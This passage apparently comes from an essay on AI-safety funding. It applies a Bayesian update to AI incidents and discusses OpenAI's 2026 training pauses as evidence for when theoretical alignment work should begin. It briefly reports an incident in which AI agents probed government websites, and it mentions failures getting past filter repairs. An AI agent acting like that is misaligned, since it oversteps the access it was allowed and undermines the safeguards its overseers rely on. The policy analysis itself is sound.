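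Incidents like these should change a funder's estimate of how likely theory is to be needed, but by less than their drama suggests. Suppose a funder thought in advance that such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if empirical methods would eventually fail, and a 60% chance if they would eventually work. The probability that theory is needed then rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14,

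and the gain from beginning now rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points. A funder who expected accidents just as much in both cases shouldn't change the estimate at all. OpenAI could investigate these failures and respond, as a gradual transition should allow. It would be more worrying if similar failures kept getting past each new repair.

The incidents also led OpenAI to pause training. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week break in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which ended on 28 August. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

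A few weeks give engineers enough time to repair a filter, but make almost no difference to a theory that needs years. The pauses matter more as evidence that companies can stop, which makes a longer pause somewhat more plausible. A longer pause could favour either starting now or waiting, depending on its length. Suppose a theory takes 25 years and advanced AI is 24 years away. With a two-year pause, theorists who start now would finish in time, but those who start in five years would not. A ten-year pause would give both groups enough time, so starting now would be unnecessary.
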